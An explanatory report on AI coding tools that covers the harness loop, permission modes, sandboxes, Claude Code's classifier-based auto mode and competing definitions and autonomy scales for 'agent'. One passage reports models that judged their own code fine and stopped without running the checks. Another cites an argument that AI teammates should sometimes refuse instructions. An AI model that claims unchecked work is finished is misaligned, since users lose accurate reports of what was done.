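# Coding assistants and coding agents: whether they need a human in the loop, and what "agent" means

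## How coding tools went from completing lines to carrying out tasks

Coding assistants are programs that help people write software using a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The best known are GitHub Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Early versions completed a line that a programmer had begun. Current versions take a request in ordinary English, search a project's files, change them, run the program to test the changes and return the result. Many people call these newer tools coding agents and describe them as autonomous. Others say they are still assistants, useful only because a person directs and checks them.

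Programmers keep a project's files in a repository, which records every change and who made it. A test is a small program that runs part of the project and checks whether the output matches what the programmer expected. Someone who wants to change shared code usually works in a separate copy called a branch, then opens a pull request, which shows the lines the change adds and removes and lets colleagues comment. If they accept the change, someone merges it into the main codebase. These practices are older than AI coding tools, and they give a team several chances to stop a bad change, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

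### The loop and the harness

A language model only produces text, so it needs a separate program, called a harness, to open files and start other programs. In Anthropic's terminology, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the model and the harness work together in OpenAI's tool. When the user types a request, the harness builds a prompt containing general instructions, a list of tools the model may use, a description of the folders and network connections it can access, and the request. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs. For example, a tool call might name the command line and give a command that prints a certain file. The harness runs the command, adds the file's contents to the prompt and sends the whole prompt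 back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call. Everything from the user's request to that final reply is one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls.

In Codex, each request to the model carries the entire conversation so far, so the prompt keeps growing. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once, and when the conversation gets near that limit, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions the person supervising the work gave early in a conversation may drop out of the summary, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the harness loads at the start of each session.

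The harness also runs every tool call, and nothing changes on the disk until it does, as UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of course slides from August 2026, explains. That makes the harness the natural place for a permission prompt, which shows the user the command or edit and waits for them to allow or refuse it. A setting in the harness controls whether the prompt appears, so the same model may need approval on some machines but not others.

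The harness also affects how well a model performs. The slides describe an experiment in which LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, kept the model fixed and changed only the harness. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8 to 66.5. The largest single gain came from requiring the model to run the checks before its work counted as finished. Under the old harness, it had often reread its own code, judged it fine and stopped. A model's reported score on a coding task therefore depends partly on the harness used.

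### One bug, three ways of working

The same slides give the example of a command-line program that crashes when the user submits an empty search. It should instead print that there are no results and return 0, the code that signals success. All other searches should behave as before.

In June 2021, GitHub opened a technical preview of Copilot, which suggested whole lines or entire functions as the programmer typed (GitHub, 2021). With line completion, the programmer does most of the work of fixing the crash. She reproduces it, reads the error, finds the function responsible and concludes that it needs a check for an empty query. She types the start of that check, and the model proposes the next two lines, one to print the message and one to return 0. The only harness is an editor extension that sends the surrounding code to the model and inserts the suggestion if she accepts it. She then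 runs the tests herself. Chat assistants produced longer passages of code, but the division of labour stayed much the same because the user still had to copy the code into the project and try it out.

Tools that ran the loop on their own, such as Devin and the open-source OpenHands, appeared in 2024 but were slow to catch on. In his review of the year, *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote that "agents" still had not really happened. Anthropic introduced Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with the Codex command-line tool in April.

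In an interactive session with one of these, the programmer starts the tool in the project folder and types the request above. The model first calls a tool to search the files for the code that handles empty queries. The harness runs the search and returns the matching lines. Claude Code's Manual mode doesn't require approval for reading, so she sees no prompt yet. The model then calls a tool to run the tests for empty searches, and a permission prompt appears. She allows it, and the harness runs the tests and returns their output, say two failures and fourteen passes. The model proposes an edit, perhaps the same two lines as before along with a new test. She can accept it, refuse it or type a correction. If she accepts, the harness writes the file, and the model's next call runs the tests again. If they still fail, the model proposes another edit. Once they pass, the model writes a closing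 message and control returns to her.

She has decided what to ask for, whether each command and edit may go ahead, and whether to keep the result. The UT Austin course separates two questions that are easy to confuse. The first, asked before the edits, is whether this is the right change to make. The second, asked before acceptance, is whether the change did what it should. The slides suggest that people get the second wrong by accepting a result because they liked the plan. People can also click through a dozen permission prompts without thinking about either question.

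The prompts are optional. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists a range of settings. One requires approval for nearly every action, another allows free editing of files but requires approval for most other commands, and a third skips almost all checks. Anthropic recommends the third only inside an isolated container or virtual machine. In March 2026 the company introduced an intermediate setting in which a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it rates as risky. Anthropic conceded in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the old default kept users from starting a large task and walking away. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on individual and team plans would start in the new mode from August. The empty-search fix then involves the same tool calls and tests, but the programmer may see no prompt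 between her request and the closing message. She can still interrupt at any point if she is watching.

Some tools are designed to let the programmer delegate a task and review the result without taking part in the steps between. GitHub launched one, the Copilot coding agent, in 2025 and extended it to subscribers on the cheaper Copilot Pro plan that June (GitHub, 2025). The programmer writes the bug up as an issue, an entry in the project's list of things to fix, and assigns it to Copilot. The harness now runs on a remote machine. As GitHub described it at launch, the service starts a virtual machine, copies the repository onto it and carries out the loop there, saving its changes to a draft pull request as it goes. The model proposes the same searches, edits and test runs as before, but the harness executes them without her approving each one. She can follow the steps in a log, and she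 gets a request for review when the work stops.

The developer now makes her decisions at the start and end of the task. She chooses and describes it, then reads the changed lines and merges them, rejects them or leaves a comment, which starts another round. GitHub also limits the agent. It can write only to branches it created, and it can access only a short list of trusted sites. Under the launch settings, the project's automated build and deployment jobs did not run on the agent's code until a person approved them. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* adds that where a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who requested the work does not count towards the required number. A second person must therefore review the work, but only in repositories whose owners require approvals.

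### What changed after June 2025

In June 2025 Willison (2025) described these tools in a way that many sceptics would still endorse. A person skilled in both the subject and the tool sets a clear task. The tool writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again until it more or less finishes or gets stuck. The person then reviews the work, "almost always" finds it unsatisfactory, and prompts again. He wrote that the "agent" is useless without that person.

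Willison's later reports show how much of this applied only to the tools of the time. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) dates the change to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. He had previously needed to correct Claude Code so often that he saw no clear gain in speed, but with Opus 4.5 the default result was generally right. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, Willison (2026) recounted that by April 2026 he could run four agents in parallel on different problems, and was worn out by 11 a.m. In November 2026 he wrote that Anthropic's latest Fable model can build any software you can imagine and describe clearly.

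This is one experienced programmer's account of tasks he chose himself, not a measurement. It still carries some weight because he had reported the opposite experience only months before. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, dates the change to the same month, and its author stopped writing code by hand around then. The essay quotes Willison, so it is not fully independent evidence.

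Willison has dropped the June 2025 account's expectation that the reviewer will find a failure almost every time, but he still thinks the skilled person matters. On *Lenny's Podcast* (Willison, 2026), he credits his engineering skills for how fast he can operate the tools, and has trouble imagining a non-specialist producing software that is good for other people to use.

### Three readings of the claim

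The claim that coding assistants work only with a human in the loop can therefore mean several things, and people who argue about it often have different meanings in mind.

The claim that coding tools need a human in the loop can be a claim about usage, meaning that people do supervise these tools. Checking this requires records of real sessions that show which permission settings people choose, how often they interrupt, and how much code they merge without reading. These records show what people do, which may not reflect what the tool requires. Until 2026, Claude Code asked for approval of every file change and shell command by default, so a good deal of supervision happened because of that default.

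The claim can also be about ability, meaning that the tools fail when nobody supervises them. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Code with Me or for Me?* that coding agents will need close human supervision until they show high reliability across diverse contexts. Testing this means letting a tool work without help, judging the result independently, and ideally comparing it with the same tool's result under supervision. Their own experiment, run in April and May 2025, instead compared how students worked with Copilot and with OpenHands, a coding agent. The twenty students used Copilot regularly but had never used an agent, and they did the same type of task with both tools. With OpenHands, task correctness was on average 35% higher and the students spent about half as much of their own time. This is good evidence, though from a small sample, that people do better with a tool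 that runs the loop. But a person was present in both conditions, so the experiment cannot show how well OpenHands would have done alone. It also predates the models that changed Willison's mind.

Finally, the claim can be about responsibility, meaning that a person must answer for the result whatever the tool is able to do. The rules for contributors in the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* take this position. A human who submits AI-written code to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, must review all of it, certify its legal origin under their own name and take full responsibility for it. An AI assistant must never send anything itself. The kernel developers do not think the tools incompetent, since the same rules require an assistant that finds a bug to write and verify a fix as well, on the grounds that an assistant able to find a bug can, with very rare exceptions,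 fix it. They require a human signature because of who can legally certify a contribution and be held to it. Whether this version of the claim is right depends on project rules, contracts and the law, and on the reasons behind them, which no test of the tool's coding ability can settle.

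## What "agent" means, and which coding tools qualify

Researchers and companies have defined "agent" in many ways over the past thirty years, and only some of their definitions require an agent to work without a person. Some people conclude that a coding tool isn't really an agent because they think it needs a human in the loop, but this follows only under the definitions with that requirement.

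"Agent" is hard to define partly because of how the word is used in ordinary English. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) traced the definitions then in use to two everyday senses: someone who acts, and someone who acts in place of another person with permission. Neither sense requires independence. For example, a trainee estate agent acts for a client even if a manager checks every letter.

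### Perceiving and acting

The broadest influential definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. Under the definition in its chapter *Intelligent Agents*, a thing is an agent if we can regard it as using sensors to perceive its surroundings and actuators ("effectors" in the first edition) to act on them. A robot might have cameras for sensors and motors for actuators. A software agent senses keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and acts by displaying text, writing files and sending packets. The definition doesn't require an agent to be clever, run for long or work unsupervised.

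Franklin and Graesser objected that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent. Russell and Norvig more or less accept this. They write that a pocket calculator could be viewed as an agent that chooses to display 4 after someone enters 2 + 2, but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They explicitly offer the concept as a way to analyse systems, not to separate agents from everything else. Citing their definition to show that Claude Code is an agent therefore establishes very little.

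The same chapter uses "autonomy" in a different sense from arguments about supervision. Russell and Norvig write that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives. They describe a dung beetle that goes through the motions of plugging its nest after someone has taken away its ball of dung. Nobody is directing the beetle, but it doesn't respond to the loss. By this standard, a coding tool that reads an unexpected test failure and changes its plan has some autonomy even if a programmer approves every command, while a backup script that has run unattended for years has almost none.

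### Independence and persistence

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a survey that shares its title with the textbook chapter, made independence from people an explicit condition. They set out a "weak notion" of agency, which they thought relatively uncontentious, with four properties:

- Autonomy: they work "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and have a degree of control over what they do and over their internal state.
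- Social ability: they communicate with other agents, and possibly with people, in some kind of shared language.
- Reactivity: they perceive their environment and respond to changes in good time.
- Pro-activeness: they pursue goals on their own initiative as well as responding to events.

According to the survey, many AI researchers meant something stronger by "agent". They described agents in terms usually applied to people, such as belief, intention and obligation.

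"Direct intervention" is hard to apply to a permission prompt. One could say that the programmer intervenes directly every time, because no command runs without her approval, or only when she refuses or corrects a command, because clicking "allow" leaves the choice of action with the model. Wooldridge and Jennings did not settle this point in 1995, but they discussed a close predecessor of today's tools, the softbot (short for "software robot"). Like a coding agent at the command line, a softbot issued commands to an operating system and interpreted the results. It might act by using the Unix command `mv` to move a file, and sense by using `ls` to list files.

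Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would separate agents from ordinary programs. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on "over time, in pursuit of its own agenda", and whose actions affect what it senses later. They add that it should not need anyone else to feed it input, or to interpret and use its output. Its agenda can consist of goals that a designer built in, so it doesn't have to choose its own.

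They tested the definition on a payroll program, which fails it for two reasons. Its output doesn't normally affect what it reads later, and after one run it "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects words as the user types might well be an agent. The task is the same in both cases, so the distinction depends on whether the program keeps running and responds to the results of its own actions.

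A coding agent meets this persistence condition during a turn, because each edit affects the result of the next test run. Between turns it does nothing, much like the payroll program. Franklin and Graesser say that a software agent "typically runs until it decides not to", which fairly describes how a turn ends.

### Control over the steps

When language models began to use tools, developers needed a word for programs in which the model decides what happens next. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, which Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote in December 2024, notes that the company's customers used "agent" in different ways. Some meant fully autonomous systems that run for long periods, and others meant programs that follow a set procedure. Anthropic calls all of these "agentic systems" and divides them by what controls the sequence of steps.

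In a workflow, a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance. In one of the article's examples, a program has a model write an outline, checks the outline against certain criteria, and then has the model write the document. In an agent, models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The model might start by searching the files or by running the tests, and it might repeat either step many times.

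This distinction doesn't depend on the user's involvement. Agents as Anthropic describes them start with a person's command or a discussion with a person, and they can stop for feedback at checkpoints or when they get stuck. The article also says that human review "remains crucial" for judging whether a coding agent's solution fits the wider system.

In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) defines a large language model (LLM) agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." In May 2025 he had recorded a similar definition from Anthropic's Hannah Moran, who told a workshop that agents are "models using tools in a loop". By "goal" he means only that the loop has a stopping condition. He considered requiring that a user set the goal, but decided against it because one model can already set goals for another.

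Willison's definition doesn't mention supervision either. If the harness waits for approval before each tool call, the model is still running tools in a loop. The programmer in the empty-search example therefore worked with an agent even when she approved every command.

### Independence returns

OpenAI's definitions of agents include a role for people. *New tools for building agents* (2025) describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on behalf of users". An October 2025 press pack, quoted by Willison (2025), says they "do work independently on behalf of the user". *A business leader’s guide to working with agents* says they act independently but "within guardrails set by humans".

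None of these sentences specifies how much help an agent can get and still count as independent. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* is more specific. It describes an agent as using a model to manage the work, choose tools, recognise when the task is complete and correct mistakes. If the agent fails, it can stop and hand control back to the user. This is close to Anthropic's account, except that the guide also describes agents as having "a high degree of independence".

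The guide excludes simple chatbots, but its first code example is a "Weather agent" with one line of instructions and one weather lookup tool. A user who asks whether it will rain gets one lookup and one answer. The example qualifies if letting the model decide whether to use the tool counts as managing the work. The word "independently" seems to add little, since an ordinary weather website also works without supervision. Willison calls OpenAI the biggest single source of confusion he knows of. In July 2025 the company launched ChatGPT agent, a product that operates a web browser. It had already released a programming kit whose agents are much closer to tools in a loop.

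### Agency as a matter of degree

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions, including those of Russell and Norvig and of Franklin and Graesser, and concluded that agency has four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control, which they grade on a six-level scale adapted from self-driving cars. Efficacy is how much a system can change its surroundings, weighted by how much those surroundings matter to people. Goal complexity ranges from a single direct aim to many subgoals that the system must balance and order. Generality is the range of tasks and domains the system can handle.

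To count as an agent, a system must at minimum pursue a goal and be able to interact with its environment and influence it. It doesn't need human-like mental states, since a robot can find its way around a room without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's. For systems that meet these minimum requirements, whether they are agents matters less than where they fall on each scale.

This suits coding tools, whose freedom varies with their settings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same model can have a very different profile depending on its environment and tools. But they go too far in saying that autonomy is a key property of all the definitions they compare. To include Russell and Norvig's definition, they describe the textbook's "acting" as autonomous action. The definition doesn't mention autonomy, and people disagree about whether acting has to be autonomous.

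Their efficacy scale also has a gap for coding tools. It covers simulated environments, physical environments, and "mediated" ones, in which a system affects the outside world only through people. A coding agent in an isolated virtual machine fits the simulated category reasonably well, and one that needs a person's approval for every action is arguably mediated. An agent that changes a live website without approval fits none of these categories, because the website is real, no person reviews the changes first, and the agent handles no physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the scheme initial guidance that needs refinement, and this gap seems a good place to start.

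### Six cases

The definitions are easiest to compare when applied to the same systems. A thermostat switches on the heating when a room gets cold. Line completion proposes the rest of a line of code for the programmer to accept. In a chatbot with search, the model decides what to look up, reads the results and searches again if needed. A fixed script always sends each new bug report to a model for a summary and then posts the summary.

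The two coding tools have the same model and run the same loop. In one, the harness requires the programmer's approval before every action. The other starts on a timer each night, runs the tests, tries to fix any failures and opens a pull request, all without anyone approving the steps.

| Definition | Thermostat | Line completion | Chatbot with search | Fixed script that calls a model | Coding tool that asks before every action | Coding tool that wakes on a schedule |
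|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig: perceives and acts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wooldridge and Jennings: weak notion | No | No | Unclear | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Franklin and Graesser: own agenda, over time | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Anthropic: model controls the steps | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Willison: tools in a loop, with a goal | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
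| OpenAI: works independently for the user | No | No | Unclear | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: four scales | Low | Low | Middling | Low | Middling | Higher |

Most of these verdicts are this report's own applications of the definitions, whose authors seldom discuss the cases. The last row gives rough positions because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't combine their scales into one score.

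Some definitions of "agent" include thermostats. Franklin and Graesser accepted that a thermostat met all their requirements, remarking that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes. *Intelligent agents*, Roli's version of the slides for Russell and Norvig's textbook, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots. A thermostat does not qualify under the definitions of Anthropic, OpenAI and Willison because it contains no language model. It fails Wooldridge and Jennings's test because it communicates with nobody and only reacts.

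A thermostat ranks surprisingly high on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale. The scale assigns the same level to a small effect in the physical world as to complete control over a simulated one, so the thermostat ties with a program that runs an entire virtual city. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel concede that the weightings may need adjustment.

Line completion closely resembles Franklin and Graesser's as-you-type spell checker. It reads what the programmer types, and each accepted suggestion becomes part of the text it reads next. Unlike the spell checker, which changes the text on its own, line completion needs someone to accept its suggestions. If a code editor accepted every suggestion automatically, line completion would more plausibly count as an agent, even though it would be no more capable.

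A chatbot with search easily passes Willison's test, because the model uses a tool, reads the result and decides whether to use it again, though few people would call the chatbot autonomous. It would fail if the program always ran one search before passing the question to the model, though a user might not be able to tell the difference. Franklin and Graesser's test gives no clear answer because the searches determine what the model reads next but change nothing on the web.

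The main disagreement over the word "agent" involves two properties, control over the sequence of steps and independence from a person, and a system can have either without the other. Under Anthropic's definition, the fixed script is a workflow even if it runs all night unattended, because a programmer chose the steps. The coding tool that asks first can't do anything without a click, but it is an agent because the model chooses the steps. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, however, mention "AI agents that merely execute predefined workflows", which would be a contradiction under Anthropic's definition.

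The schedule in the final column matters less than it seems to. Franklin and Graesser asked whether a payroll program would count as somewhat independent if it started itself on a certain day of the month. A timer set by a person gives a program no more initiative than a button pressed by one. The scheduled coding tool qualifies under Franklin and Graesser's definition mainly because tonight's repair affects tomorrow's test results, and under OpenAI's and Wooldridge and Jennings's mainly because nobody approves the steps. If the harness waited for approval each night, those verdicts would be unclear again.

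### Whether the word is still useful

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that disagreement on this scale does damage. Two papers from one AI conference had "agents" in the title, but one described several language models that work together on medical decisions, and the other described systems that learn hide-and-seek by trial and error. Each agent benchmark also reflects its creators' assumptions about what an agent is, so it may be unclear what a comparison between two benchmarks would show. Bent also worries that policymakers will write rules around an incomplete or outdated definition.

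Bent proposes a minimum standard for calling a system an agent. The system must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep some record of the environment's state that informs its decisions. Bent then grades systems that meet this standard on environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and autonomy. Since the minimum standard doesn't include autonomy, a coding tool that asks for approval before every action could qualify as an agent.

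Bent's threshold is hard to apply. Bent treats language models with tools as an edge case, which may qualify if they show goal-directed behaviour "beyond simple pattern matching". People who doubt that coding tools are agents often doubt that they show such behaviour, and Bent gives no test for it, though the paper does call for measurable standards. Bent's classifications also aren't fully consistent. The paper rules out expert systems partly because they don't learn, but counts a robot vacuum cleaner as an agent even though, by Bent's own description, it can't improve with experience.

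"Agent" never had an agreed meaning, so "diluted" is also the wrong word. Franklin and Graesser collected ten competing definitions in 1996. In 1995, Wooldridge and Jennings repeated a colleague's remark that the question "what is an agent?" was as embarrassing for their field as "what is intelligence?" was for the rest of AI. They warned that "agent" might become a "noise" term, but added that disagreement over terminology hardly matters if people are building useful things. Bent acknowledges fifty years of ambiguity and argues that the problems it causes now outweigh the inconvenience of changing the terminology. That is a better argument than dilution, since far more people buy, use and regulate things called agents now than in 1995.

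Willison came to the opposite conclusion about a month after Bent's paper appeared. He had once asked for definitions of "agent" on Twitter and received 211, which a language model sorted into thirteen groups. As late as August 2025 he called the term "infuriatingly vague". By 18 September he found he could use it in conversation without defining it. If a developer told him she was building an agent, he would now assume she meant a model that uses tools in a loop.

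His claim covers only people who build software with language models. He expected others to keep talking about travel agents and replacement staff, and advised asking them what they meant. Even specialists did not all agree. A month later, Willison noted that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used "agent" to mean something like an employee or intern.

*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) supports a limited version of his view. It surveyed 22 systems and found that vendors' product labels generally indicate how the products work. A "copilot" typically picks one action at a time for the user to confirm or undo, while companies that switched to the label "agent" had usually moved to systems that plan and carry out several steps themselves. The coding agents of four major providers all had the same basic design, a loop in which the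 model reasons, uses a tool and examines the result.

Weber worked alone, largely from vendors' descriptions, and presents the sample as illustrative. Weber also classifies coding agents as showing the user only the final result, which doesn't fit the approval prompts in Claude Code's Manual mode. Still, the survey is good evidence that companies selling coding agents mean roughly the same thing by the term.

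Definitions still vary outside that group, and sometimes within technical research. Weber says that the terminology "has not yet converged" and counts any component that takes a prompt and returns a response as an agent, with or without tools. This definition is much looser than Willison's and would include line completion. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, still find no widely accepted definition, but Bent contributed to both papers, so the second isn't an independent check on the first. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), also says there is "no consensus on what defines an agent", then lists features that agents commonly share.

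Willison was therefore right about the people who build coding tools, and he had good reason to limit his claim to them. Programmers will usually understand each other when they say "coding agent", but they should explain the term when talking to a lawyer, a manager or a philosopher.

### A dispute about words or about tools

One way to test whether a disagreement is only about words is to give both sides all the facts and see what they still disagree about. Suppose two colleagues watch a programmer fix the empty-search bug with a coding tool in Manual mode. One calls the tool an agent because the model chose which files to read and what to change. The other calls it an assistant because the programmer approved each command and edit. They agree about who chose each step, who approved it and what the tests showed, so on this question they disagree only about what "agent" means.

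They might still disagree about what would have happened without her. Perhaps the tool would have produced the same fix alone and every click was a formality, or perhaps she stopped a bad edit or would have stopped one on a harder task. No definition of "agent" can resolve this disagreement, because it is about what the tool can do.

Whether a tool counts as an agent is a separate question from how well it works. Under a definition that requires independence, changing a permission setting can turn an assistant into an agent without changing the model. A tool that isn't an agent in this sense has someone supervising it, but it might work just as well without her. A tool can also satisfy Willison's definition and still get most of its tasks wrong, because a loop with a goal may never reach it.

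*(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) points out that software engineers and philosophers use related words for different things. Engineers call a system agentic if it pursues goals with tools and some autonomy, whereas many philosophers tie agency to intentional action and the mental states that cause it. The objection that no coding tool can be an agent because it has no intentions relies on the philosophers' sense. Whether a language model can have intentions is a substantive question, but the answer wouldn't tell a team whether to review the model's pull requests, since teams also review code from human programmers, who do have intentions.

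The choice of definition also matters because people act on what the word leads them to expect. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which users were unsure what agents could do and what their own role was. Some misunderstood when they needed to take over. Others hesitated to send a prompt because they couldn't predict how far the agent would go, a habit the researchers called "prompt gambling". These users couldn't tell from the word "agent" whether the tool would ask before acting or when it would stop, and they needed to know both.

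*Mind The Gap* (2026) finds no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI and proposes one based on the documentation of six developers. The proposed definition covers systems that plan and carry out several steps "with minimal human intervention once objectives are set". The nightly coding tool fits that definition, but the one that asks before every action probably doesn't, even though both can run the same commands and a user can turn off the prompts mid-session. A rule that specifies the commands and who must approve them would apply to both tools, whether or not they count as agents.

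## Levels of autonomy

A programmer can turn off a coding tool's permission prompts halfway through a task. This makes the tool more autonomous, because it then does more without her, but it doesn't make the tool more capable at programming.

### The same tool with the prompts on and off

Suppose the programmer with the empty-search bug runs Claude Code on two copies of her project, each in an isolated container, with the same model, tools and request. In the first she uses Manual mode, so the harness waits for her approval before every edit and most commands. In the second she uses the mode that skips almost all permission checks. Anthropic notes that instructions to the model can change what it tries to do but not what the harness allows.

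If she approves everything in the first session, the model can make the same searches, edits and test runs in both. If she goes to lunch instead, the first session stops at its first approval prompt, while the second may be finished when she gets back. The first session stopped only because it needed her approval, so the difference doesn't show whether the tool could have fixed the bug there, or whether the second session's fix is any good.

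Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and that autonomy need not rise with capability. They define autonomy as how far the developers designed the agent to work without its user's involvement, and use capability to mean roughly what benchmarks measure. They distinguish both from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, where "intention" can be anything that prompts an action. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision has less agency and more autonomy than one that has many tools but keeps stopping for feedback. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead count autonomy as one dimension of agency, so the two papers can describe the same tool in conflicting terms.

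OpenAI's Codex has separate controls for the two properties. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that the sandbox limits which files Codex can change and whether it can reach the internet, while the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the sandbox mostly controls agency and the approval policy controls autonomy. A user can tell Codex never to ask, and either restrict it to reading files or remove the sandbox entirely. Codex is equally unsupervised in both cases, but in the first it can't change the project. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that under the `on-request` policy Codex asks only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, so enlarging the sandbox also reduces the number of questions.

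The word "autonomy" makes these properties easy to confuse because it has two everyday senses. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) calls them self-sufficiency and self-directedness. Self-sufficiency is how far something can operate without outside help, like a robot vacuum cleaner that can clean a whole room. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, which a Mars rover lacked because NASA engineers controlled it tightly. Turning off the prompts makes a coding tool more self-directed but no more self-sufficient. Someone who says that coding tools aren't autonomous may mean only that people still control them, or may mean that the tools would fail without help, which is a claim about capability.

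Changing modes in a real product often alters more than the permission prompts. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier blocks some actions that a person might have allowed. According to Anthropic, the mode also nudges the model to keep working rather than ask clarifying questions. If a task turned out worse in auto mode than in Manual mode, the lack of human review would be only one possible cause.

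### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues divide autonomy into five levels and name each after the user's role. They illustrate all five with the same agent and the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, and change only how the agent involves the user. The empty-search bug could illustrate the levels just as well.

At level 1 the user is an operator. She plans the work, and the agent either helps on request or makes suggestions that she can accept. For example, she finds a faulty function, begins typing a check for an empty query and accepts the agent's suggestion for the rest of the line.

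At level 2 she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and she edits it directly, perhaps giving herself the new test and leaving the search function to the agent. They work at the same time and can see each other's progress. If the agent starts rewriting code unrelated to empty searches, she can take over and finish the edit herself.

At level 3 she is a consultant. The agent does most of the planning and the work, but asks her for knowledge and preferences. It might ask whether other programs rely on the success code, or how she would like the message worded. She answers in words, and the agent revises its work. She may be unable to take over directly.

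At level 4 she is an approver. The agent contacts her only when it can't get past an obstacle or is about to do something consequential. It chooses the wording of the message without asking. If the tests need a database password that she hasn't shared, it stops and requests one. She may also have told it beforehand to ask before installing anything.

At level 5 she is an observer. The agent makes every decision, and if the password is missing it looks for another way to test the fix. She can read a log of what it does, but her only control is an emergency off switch.

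Feng and colleagues don't regard level 5 as the goal. They think its risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases, though it could be justified in closed environments, or on problems so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse. They recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that requires expertise, even when the agent can plan the work itself.

### An older scale and a stricter one

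The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published ten levels of automation in 1978, after studying remotely operated underwater robots. According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not.

Johnson and colleagues reproduce the condensed version that most later researchers used. At level 1 the computer offers no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and then informs the human, always at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

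A permission prompt is clearly at level 5. A command that runs without approval and then appears on the screen is at level 7. If the command is instead recorded in a log that the user has to open, it is closer to level 8. But Sheridan and Verplank's original table covered only "a single elemental decisive step", and Johnson and colleagues complain that later researchers stretched it to cover whole activities. A coding session can involve hundreds of steps at different levels. Even in Manual mode, Claude Code reads files at about level 7 and edits them at level 5.

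The 1978 levels also leave out who made the plan. A programmer who approves each command is at level 5 whether the commands carry out her plan or the model's. The five user roles capture this difference. A related problem is who picks the options. Johnson and colleagues question whether a person holds the power when a computer narrows her choices to three and she can't find out what it left out. Someone looking at a proposed edit is in a similar position, because the prompt shows her only one solution.

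In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) adapts the levels used for self-driving cars. A factory arm that repeats fixed motions is at level 0, a grammar checker that suggests corrections is at level 1, and a robot vacuum that needs help with new obstacles is at level 2. Changing a system's settings isn't always enough to move it up a level. To reach level 3, a system must itself decide when to return control to a person, like a surgical robot that stitches a wound alone but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. At level 4 the system has full autonomy but people can override it, and at level 5 it needs no human oversight under any conditions.

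Turning off permission prompts can therefore raise a coding tool's level on one scale and not on the other. A tool that carries on after a serious mistake lacks the ability to recognise when to hand over, however much freedom it has. Mirsky emphasises judgement because the paper's main argument is that artificial teammates should sometimes refuse instructions, as a guide dog refuses to lead its handler into traffic.

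Level 4 in the scheme of Feng and colleagues contains a weaker form of this requirement, because an agent that asks only about consequential actions has to identify them. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that users could specify the conditions in advance, so that a rule identifies the actions. Claude Code's auto mode uses both rules and a classifier model. Anthropic says that if the classifier blocks an action three times in a row, or twenty times in total, the harness pauses auto mode and starts prompting the user again. A counter, rather than the model doing the work, triggers this handover. Whether such a system meets Mirsky's third level depends on whether "the system" includes the harness and the classifier.

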